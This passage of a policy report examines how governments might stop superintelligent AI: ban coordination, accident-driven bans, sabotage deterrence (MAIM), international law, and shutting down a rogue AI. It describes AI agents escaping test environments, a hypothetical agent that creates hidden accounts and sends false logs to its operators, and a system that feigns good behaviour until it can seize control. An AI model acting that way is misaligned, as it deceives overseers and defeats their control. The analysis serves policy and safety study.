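Inspections can make up for a lack of trust. If they exposed cheating so early that a state racing alone gained only 5 and the other lost only 5, a state at p = 0.3 would need to see only a one-in-six chance that its rival would stop.

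The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **The value of winning.** If leaders thought victory was worth 50 and defeat would cost 50, they would race at any p below 0.5. If they thought nobody could control a superintelligence, as Grace argues, winning would be worth nothing and they would have no reason to race.
- **The effect of competition on safety.** Two racers may take more risks than one. If p were 0.4 with two and 0.15 with one, a state whose rival was racing would lose 35 by stopping and 40 by racing. But a state whose rival had stopped would gain 5 by racing alone, so each would want the other to be the one that stopped.
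- **The number of developers.** If five countries each had an independent 90% chance of stopping, all five would stop only 59% of the time.
- **Time.** Real governments choose again and again. They can stop in small steps, watch what the other side does and start again if it cheats.

### Reflection, persuasion and accidents

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways in which governments might overcome the obstacles to a ban.

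The first possibility is reflection, in which public debate persuades the major governments. Leaders might decide that building such systems is wrong, as people did with slavery. They might also ban AI out of self-interest, because it could upset an order that keeps them in power. Self-interest could persuade leaders in an authoritarian country, where campaigners have little influence. Moral persuasion is probably too slow. British campaigners founded their main society against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament didn't abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

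AI systems might also persuade people to ban further research. Cappelen and colleagues cite the law professor Peter Salib, who argues that AI systems may not want to improve themselves. But governments would have good reason to distrust the advice of a system that was already persuasive enough to convince the world's governments to agree to a ban.

The third way is a warning shot, an AI accident or near-accident that is serious enough to change policy but leaves recovery possible. Besides changing beliefs, it could help governments coordinate by drawing attention to one obvious thing to ban. If an AI agent copied itself onto thousands of computers and shut down a country's hospitals, governments might quickly agree to ban systems that can copy themselves.

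According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident is more likely to cause a ban if:

- it is large;
- an AI system clearly caused it;
- changing a few features of the system could not easily have prevented it.

Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely to happen. Suppose an accident that kills 100 people has a 50% chance of happening in the next decade and a 2% chance of causing a ban if it does. For one that kills 100,000, the figures are 10% and 30%, and for one that kills a billion, 1% and 90%. The chance of a ban through each kind of accident is then 1%, 3% and 0.9%. On these invented numbers, the middle-sized accident is the most likely to lead to a ban, but the chance is still small.

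A high death toll doesn't necessarily lead to a ban either. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than one million, yet governments haven't banned cars or polluting devices in general. Even a sudden global disaster may not produce quick agreement. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic treaty in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread.

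A near-accident might be enough to bring rival governments to agree to a ban if people believed that disaster had been likely. Cappelen and colleagues also mention that supporters of a ban could fake an accident. If anyone exposed the fraud, governments would be less likely to believe a real warning later.

The July 2026 incidents, in which AI agents left their test environments, met only some of the conditions for a persuasive accident. AI systems had clearly caused the break-ins, but the damage was small and a more secure test environment looked like an obvious remedy. In September, 20 countries and the European Commission cited the incidents in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but they asked for better testing and oversight instead of a ban.

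### Is it right to let accidents happen?

If accidents can lead to a ban, preventing them may make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues give an example they call the "Crucial Scenario". In 2030 an AI system tries to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because nobody is hurt, governments don't act, and companies keep making AI more powerful. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time.

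Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest "accident leveraging", working to raise the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. They think people who favour this approach may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to requiring licences beforehand, because licences prevent more accidents. The approach would also involve blaming the whole industry for an accident instead of a few bad companies. But Cappelen and colleagues don't say people should let any particular accident happen, since its effect on the chance of a ban might be negligible.

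Whether a safety measure is worth taking can depend on how much it lowers the chance of a ban. Suppose a measure would save 100,000 lives but lower the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and a ban would cut the risk of extinction by ten points. The measure would then raise the risk of extinction by 0.1 points, or eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If the reduction in the chance of a ban were a thousand times smaller, the measure would cause 8,000 expected deaths and be well worth taking. Nobody can estimate the effect accurately enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

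Vredenburgh agrees that accidents are a more promising route than reflection, but she objects that a regulator who enforces safety rules weakly in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban is using the victims merely as a means to help other people. Under the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than harm that is only foreseen, a regulator who loosened the same rules to promote economic growth would not be using anyone in this way, but she would also not be aiming for an accident of the right size. Vredenburgh concludes that if officials respect this moral limit, survival by this route is mostly a matter of luck.

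The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred add practical objections in *Automation and Its Discontents*. Companies that profit from AI can describe a small accident as a fault they have already fixed, and a huge accident may come too late. A system that behaved well until it could seize control would give no warning.

The moral objections are strongest against anyone who allows an accident or hopes for one. They don't apply to people who try to prevent accidents but also prepare to respond if one happens, for example by drafting a treaty and testing ways to verify it. Such preparation would also count as accident leveraging under Cappelen and colleagues' definition, though it still depends on a suitable accident happening in time. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

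### A labour movement against automation

Sterri and Skjelbred think unemployment could create stronger demand for a ban than accidents could. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions might join with small businesses and others who stood to lose. Companies would find it harder to dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault. Labour organisations also have more members than AI safety groups and might coordinate across borders to demand a global ban on frontier research.

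The job losses would have to be fast. If they were gradual, many people would find other work or blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might, in the short run, favour faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

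Like accident leveraging, this means letting people suffer for a political goal. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that it is ethically dubious but think it is less objectionable than accident leveraging, because society generally allows companies to replace workers with machines and most people benefit in the long run. That defence is weaker for someone who wants automation because it will hurt people, and who also opposes helping those who lose their jobs.

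They also discuss how mass unemployment could make the world more dangerous. A larger number of skilled people might be willing to use AI for terrorism. Angry voters might choose authoritarian leaders who are less interested in cooperating with other countries, and international tension could raise the risk of nuclear war.

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that a coalition to slow automation would be hard to build before workers felt threatened. A ban on using AI at work might also leave companies free to keep developing it. If the ban later ended, much stronger systems would arrive all at once.

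Another objection is that dangerous systems could appear before enough people lose their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that AI companies need to sell products to attract investment, so widespread automation should come first. That order seems less certain now that companies use AI to speed up their own research. A company could develop a far more powerful model while most employers were still learning to use the previous one.

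The evidence so far doesn't show the sudden shock this strategy needs. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

Secrecy is another problem. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine some activists speeding up automation while others organise its victims. If workers found out, they would probably trust neither group.

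Even a successful workers' movement might not produce the right ban. Workers want to keep their jobs and incomes, and a government could satisfy many of them by restricting automation or taxing AI companies without stopping the training of any model. The movement would also struggle in China, where the Communist Party controls the only legal trade union federation. Chinese leaders worry about unrest, but they could respond by slowing automation at home while continuing AI research.

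### Public opinion and the campaign for a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden.

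The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that developers should never create superhuman AI, or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue, and the 64% includes both people who wanted a permanent ban and people who wanted only proof of safety.

Polls from 2026 also show that Americans are worried. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, found that 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But neither result measures support for a ban, and people worried about AI may still vote on other issues. Attitudes also differed across the 32 countries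 in an Ipsos survey, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, has concentrated on lawmakers. Its *Superintelligent AI* says that governments can prevent the risk of extinction by prohibiting superintelligence. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The more than 70 who wrote to Andy Burnham in September 2026 went further and supported Sobel's ban, Stan reported. They are a sizeable group, but only about one in twenty members of the two houses.

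American campaigners have the Sanders-Casar bill. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links it and the British bill to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. National bans could encourage other countries by showing that a government was willing to stop. But in the two-state model, a country that stops alone may fall behind.

### Calls to ban, slow down or test

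World leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, but most of their proposals fell well short of a ban.

| Who | What they asked for | Would it stop superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Yes |
| Supporters of the British and American bills | National bans and an international agreement | Yes, if enough countries joined |
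| Future of Life Institute (September 2026) | Licences, liability and an end to AI systems improving themselves | Possibly |
| UN Secretary-General António Guterres | "Responsible pacing" | It might delay it |
| 20 countries and the European Commission | Testing, common standards and perhaps a new international institution | Not by itself |
| Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the UN | International safeguards and common standards | Not by itself |
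| US government | No pause and no new global governance | No |
| Chinese government | Open-source models and each country's freedom to choose its technology | No |
| British government | One set of global safety standards | Not by itself |

The Finnish and Norwegian leaders were among those who signed the Call for Control on 21 September, but the United States, China and Britain did not sign. The call's most ambitious request was for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain levels of ability. Such an institution could later administer a ban, but the signatories did not propose what governments should do once they met.

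Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council two days later. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do. In AsiaOne's account, neither asked for a ban. Their warnings may make governments take the danger more seriously, but most of the safeguards they requested would let their companies keep developing AI.

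In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but thought they weren't enough. He wanted every country to license AI systems before both development and release, and to bar companies from its market if they couldn't meet basic safety requirements.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council he agreed with the company heads that the world couldn't leave the problem to them. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. So the British government takes the danger seriously, but it still opposes Sobel's ban.

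Another group of governments met companies in Paris on 9 November. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands promised to develop common methods for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, but no Chinese company did. Common tests could help governments reach similar estimates of the danger, which the two-state model suggests they need. But the tests could also reassure governments enough to make a ban less likely.

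### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued the talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. A government that intends to keep racing would still have this reason to talk.

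At the next summit, in Washington in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks aren't specifically about systems that far exceed humans. The Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue".

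The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides also expected to share ways of testing models before release. But after the September summit Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the week of the UN meetings, Trump had also rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause.

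China's government has been friendlier to international talks. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), it called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI. But its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked countries that sought "digital hegemony." He also promoted open-source models, which would be difficult to combine with a ban because published weights stay in circulation.

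Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the new agreement limits only how armed forces use AI and doesn't stop companies from making it more powerful, and Bessent described no way to check compliance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said American companies had to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that week.

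These agreements resemble the early stages of MIRI's plan, which come before any limits on training. An incident channel could build some trust if both sides used it honestly. But a government would learn only about the accidents its rival chose to report, which is little evidence that the rival would stop. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Inducements, sanctions and middle powers

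Other countries could try to change what the United States and China gain from racing. In the two-state model at p = 0.3, a penalty of 10 on any state that races would reduce the trust each needs before stopping from two-thirds to one-third. A penalty of more than 20 would make stopping the best choice whatever the other state did. A reward of the same size for stopping would have the same effect.

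Rewards would probably work best on smaller countries. Members of a ban could share existing AI systems with them, provide chips for permitted uses or pay for medical research, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helps its poorer members. Fewer countries would then be willing to host a banned project. The United States and China are too rich for such offers to matter much, so the main reward for each would be that the other stopped.

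*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes that countries other than the two largest powers form a coalition, give up superintelligence themselves, and put economic pressure on countries that continue to pursue it. Some potential members have unusual power over the chip supply. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling and servicing lithography machines, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Taiwan could limit what TSMC makes for foreign customers.

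Such an embargo wouldn't remove chips that companies already owned, so it might take years to slow the leading developers. It would also hurt the United States more than China, which already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and is developing its own chips. Unless the coalition found another way to press China, for example by restricting its exports, American leaders would have more reason to fear falling behind.

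The United States could also retaliate. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence, Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Dutch company ASML's machines contain American parts. The Netherlands was an original signatory of the Call for Control, but South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were not, and a coalition without those three would have much less control over chips.

The record of sanctions is modest. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of 174 cases since the First World War. The political scientist Robert Pape thought the true rate was far lower, because many of the successes counted in an earlier edition were due to military force or weren't successes. Most cases also involved a strong country pressing a weaker one, whereas middle powers would be pressing stronger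 countries over a technology those countries consider vital.

Access to customers may be easier to use as leverage. The EU already has the power to keep some models off its market, and a larger group of countries could refuse products from any company that tried to build superintelligence. A company that earned $50 billion a year, 30% of it in these countries, would lose $15 billion a year. That might persuade a company that depended on sales to stop, but not one that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions, or a government that paid for the work itself.

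Middle powers could also write a treaty that took effect only after the United States, China and other named countries had joined. Each government could then promise to stop without the risk of stopping alone. If p were above 0.2 and both sides trusted the inspections, neither would gain by cheating. If p were lower, the treaty would also need penalties.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. Even so, nearly every country has stopped testing nuclear weapons, and an international network of sensors monitors for explosions. A similar AI treaty could let governments build an inspection system before the two largest powers were ready to join, but developers could legally continue their work in the meantime.

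## Could one country stop another's AI project by sabotage or force?

A country could probably delay a rival's AI project by sabotage or bombing, but a single attack is unlikely to end it. Most attacks on nuclear programmes set them back months or a few years, and some of the targeted countries then continued in secret. Between nuclear powers, the threat of such attacks might lead both sides to slow down, or it might start a war. The risk of escalation is lower if governments have already agreed what to forbid, although even then an attack might be illegal.

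### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could overpower every other state, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. They conclude that rivals would disable any project to build one before it succeeded, and that if every government expected this, none would try for dominance.

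The attacks would become more severe in steps:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage.** They secretly damage the training run or the equipment.
3. **Open cyberattacks.** The state attacks data centres or their power supply without hiding its role.
4. **Physical attacks.** It destroys data centres with missiles or drones.
5. **Wider hostilities.** It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

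The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. MAIM instead relies on striking first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that has published several critiques of MAIM, objects that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from turning nuclear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with inspections.

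Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't advocating attacks. They think states already have the motive and means to attack, and that agreed steps, remote data centres and inspections would make the standoff safer.

For deterrence to work, a rival must be able to see the project, and both sides must know roughly what would provoke an attack. An attack must also delay the project enough, and the threat must be believable without leading to a wider war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) divides these into seven conditions and concludes that MAIM probably wouldn't be effective or stable.

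### Seeing the project in time

Satellites can photograph large data centres but can't show how capable the models inside are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better methods had reduced the computing power it needed. A government may miss such an advance and let its rival win the race, or it may mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and start an unnecessary war.

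False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 10 of the world's 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous projects and about 50 harmless ones, so if a government attacked every flagged project, about 85% of its targets would be harmless.

A government also has to act before the rival finishes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines a country's breakout time as the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If a government took two months to notice a project, one to confirm its suspicions and one to attack, it could stop only projects with a breakout time of more than four months. Hendrycks and Khoja note that in most projections, AI systems doing research on their own take months or years to reach superintelligence. David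 Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take days or weeks.

Barnett and Scher add that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments spy on and sabotage the work. Spies could also copy what they found. A defender of MAIM, commenting on an essay that criticizes it, argues that stealing a model's weights is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. The theft might restore the balance of power, but if the model was itself dangerous, a second government would now have it.

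### Deciding when to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a forbidden activity is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that intervening at that point would be very late. Companies could also approach it gradually. If AI systems did 60% of a company's research one year, then 75%, 90% and 97%, no single increase would clearly justify an attack.

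Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company can pass an important stage of AI research without outsiders knowing, and its own government might not know either.

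MIRI would prefer limits that apply earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered in data centres. Rivals could see violations more easily and would have longer to respond, but such early limits would also delay useful AI.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, Iraq (1981) | A French-built reactor that was not yet running | Disputed | Expanded a secret weapons programme |
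| Israel on Al Kibar, Syria (2007) | A nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | Did not rebuild it |
| Stuxnet on Natanz, Iran (about 2009–10) | About 1,000 centrifuges | From almost none to two years | Replaced them and added thousands more |
| Israel and the United States on Iran (June 2025) | Much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium | From a few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

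The bombing of Osirak may have made an Iraqi bomb more likely. French technicians and international inspectors would have watched the reactor, so making plutonium there secretly would have been difficult. After the bombing, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into enriching uranium at hidden sites. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000, although some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved wrong. Iraq had still not built a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

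Stuxnet was a computer worm, probably American and Israeli, that made Iranian centrifuges break. MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. A 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers cut this to about 6,000, removing roughly 13 times as many as Stuxnet had destroyed. The reduction didn't last, because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran expanded its programme again.

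In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors then lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. An attack on a known AI data centre could likewise make a country's AI project harder to monitor if it persuaded the government to hide its next data centre.

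Intervention worked best against Syria, but Syria was poor and had depended on North Korean help. The United States and China could rebuild much more easily.

### How far an attack would set back AI

Frontier data centres are easier targets than buried enrichment plants. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could restart from the last good copy, and they could also move the work elsewhere. If a cyberattack disabled 11% of a project's chips, the same share as the centrifuges Stuxnet disabled, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. The attack would have to disable 90% of the chips to stretch the run to 1,000 days.

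Repeated attacks could delay a project for longer or even stop it. If a state attacked every six months and each attack set the project back three months, a 12-month project would take two years. If each attack set it back five months, the project would take six years, and at six months, it would never finish. However, Barnett and Scher warn that sabotage may stop working as each side strengthens its defences. MIRI reports that in war games, covert sabotage usually slowed both countries' projects, but neither sabotage nor air strikes stopped them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress without stopping it permanently.

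Iran has shown that cheap drones can put a data centre out of action. On 1 March 2026, its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks interrupted banking and payments. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

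Iran struck Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in response to American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. It wasn't trying to stop anyone from training a model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military used Amazon's cloud to run a version of Claude, but the military didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected its work. Iran was also already at war and hitting nearby targets. To stop an American AI project by force, China would have to strike the mainland of a nuclear power across the Pacific.

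Even a likely attack may not deter a government that would lose little by trying. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argue that giving up a project leaves a government about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. For example, if a project would be worth ten times what it costs, a government should try it unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include attacks on other targets, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still help, because the rival would have to spend heavily on defences and might choose less dangerous research methods.

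### Would the threat lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the target could threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of ambiguous threat in support of MAIM, but here it would protect the AI project. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

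Starting with small attacks would let a government show it was serious while leaving time to negotiate. It would also give the rival time to disperse its chips or strike first. If each side believed the other was about to attack, both would have a reason to act quickly even if neither wanted a war, a situation Mazarr and colleagues call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since governments already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks. But a policy of attacking AI projects could make leaders more willing to attack. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see the AI competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat, so the pressure to attack may be weaker than MAIM's proponents assume.

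Barnett and Scher call a world like this the "threat of sabotage" scenario. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as medium. Under a coordinated halt, the policy they favour, they rate both risks as low. Threats of sabotage may stop either country from gaining a large lead, but both could still build unsafe systems for economic reasons.

### A rough estimate

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, using an American project and a Chinese attacker as the example:

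- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China would take actions that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States would then back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM delays AI by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of the delay should be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The remaining 17% is the chance that China causes the delay but the United States doesn't back down, which might mean war. These are one researcher's guesses, but based on them, a delay seems easier to achieve than a peaceful settlement.

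### Making AI projects harder to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving either country a sudden, overwhelming advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, partly to avoid disrupting American progress.

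This approach would reduce the temptation to strike first, but also make a dangerous project harder to stop from outside. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Mazarr's plan is therefore much more attractive to someone who mainly fears war than to someone who expects a superintelligence to escape control.

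### Using force to uphold a ban

In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote that countries that had agreed to stop frontier AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would allow such "protective actions" if there was credible evidence of dangerous AI work. Any force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attackers could not occupy the country. Members would agree not to treat these actions as aggression.

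A shared rule reduces the guesswork in deciding whether to attack. Suppose a government discovers 5,000 AI chips at a secret site. Under MAIM, it would have to judge whether the project threatened its survival, whereas under the draft agreement an unregistered cluster of that size is a violation. The host country also knows how to avoid an attack. It would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's request, and could either show that the chips were harmless or shut them down.

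Under a ban, fewer countries would also be likely to defend the target. In a race, an attack on one great power's project might bring in its allies. If the United States and China both supported the ban, a smaller country that broke it would have no strong protector. The ban's members would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and the target would know that they wanted to close a data centre, not overthrow its government.

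These advantages largely disappear if the United States or China is the violator. Each could veto an inspection, and bombing either one could start a nuclear war. The procedures may also be too slow. An accused country has five days to explain itself, which is long enough for 10,000 H100s to exceed the training limit. Members might feel pressure to attack before they had checked the evidence, even though exceeding the limit wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligence.

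Even when the rule is clear, a country could act on wrong evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they wrongly believed it still had banned weapons. The draft agreement lets members complain about misuse of protective actions, but a complaint can't reverse the damage from an air strike.

### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threatening or using force against another state, so a public policy of bombing rivals' data centres could break the rule before any attack took place. Many governments think a cyberattack counts as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb would. International law has no general ban on spying. Secretly spoiling a training run falls between spying and a destructive attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it is legal.

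Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An AI project that might become dangerous in six months wouldn't meet this test.

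Some lawyers would also ask whether a state that waited would lose its last chance to defend itself. That argument fits superintelligence better, since it might be impossible to stop once it existed. But both sides in a race could use the argument, each calling the other's project an intolerable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that other states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, but the Charter doesn't treat research as an armed attack.

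Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Osirak, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The United States struck Iran in June 2025 and claimed collective self-defence on Israel's behalf. The council didn't condemn those strikes, and the United States could have vetoed any attempt to do so.

The Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace. This takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. It could authorise an attack on a smaller country's AI project, as it authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but any of those five permanent members could veto an attack on its own project.

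A treaty like MIRI's couldn't fully replace the UN Security Council's permission. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter take priority over those in other treaties, and a treaty doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it. A member might consent in advance to an attack on its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still be valid if its government objected at the time of the attack.

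## Could emergency action, a guardian AI or a non-human power stop a dangerous AI?

If people acted quickly, they could probably stop a dangerous AI that was running in a few known data centres. No existing method would reliably stop one that had spread around the world. A guardian AI might keep anyone from building a dangerous AI, but people would have to trust it with enormous power, and nobody yet knows how to make an AI that trustworthy. Rescue by God, aliens or the makers of a simulated universe is possible in principle, but there is little evidence for it, and people can do almost nothing to make it more likely.

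### A rogue AI in a known place

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps for stopping an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and least precise step.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
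| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Switch off the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Switch off the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Force others to cut the site's network links | Network companies | They miss one link, or the legal powers prove inadequate |
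| Cut off the electricity | Power company or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

In their example, a medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The original developer can't switch it off because it doesn't control the firm's copy.

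Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order. Even an immediate power cut might not work, because in two recent incidents data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

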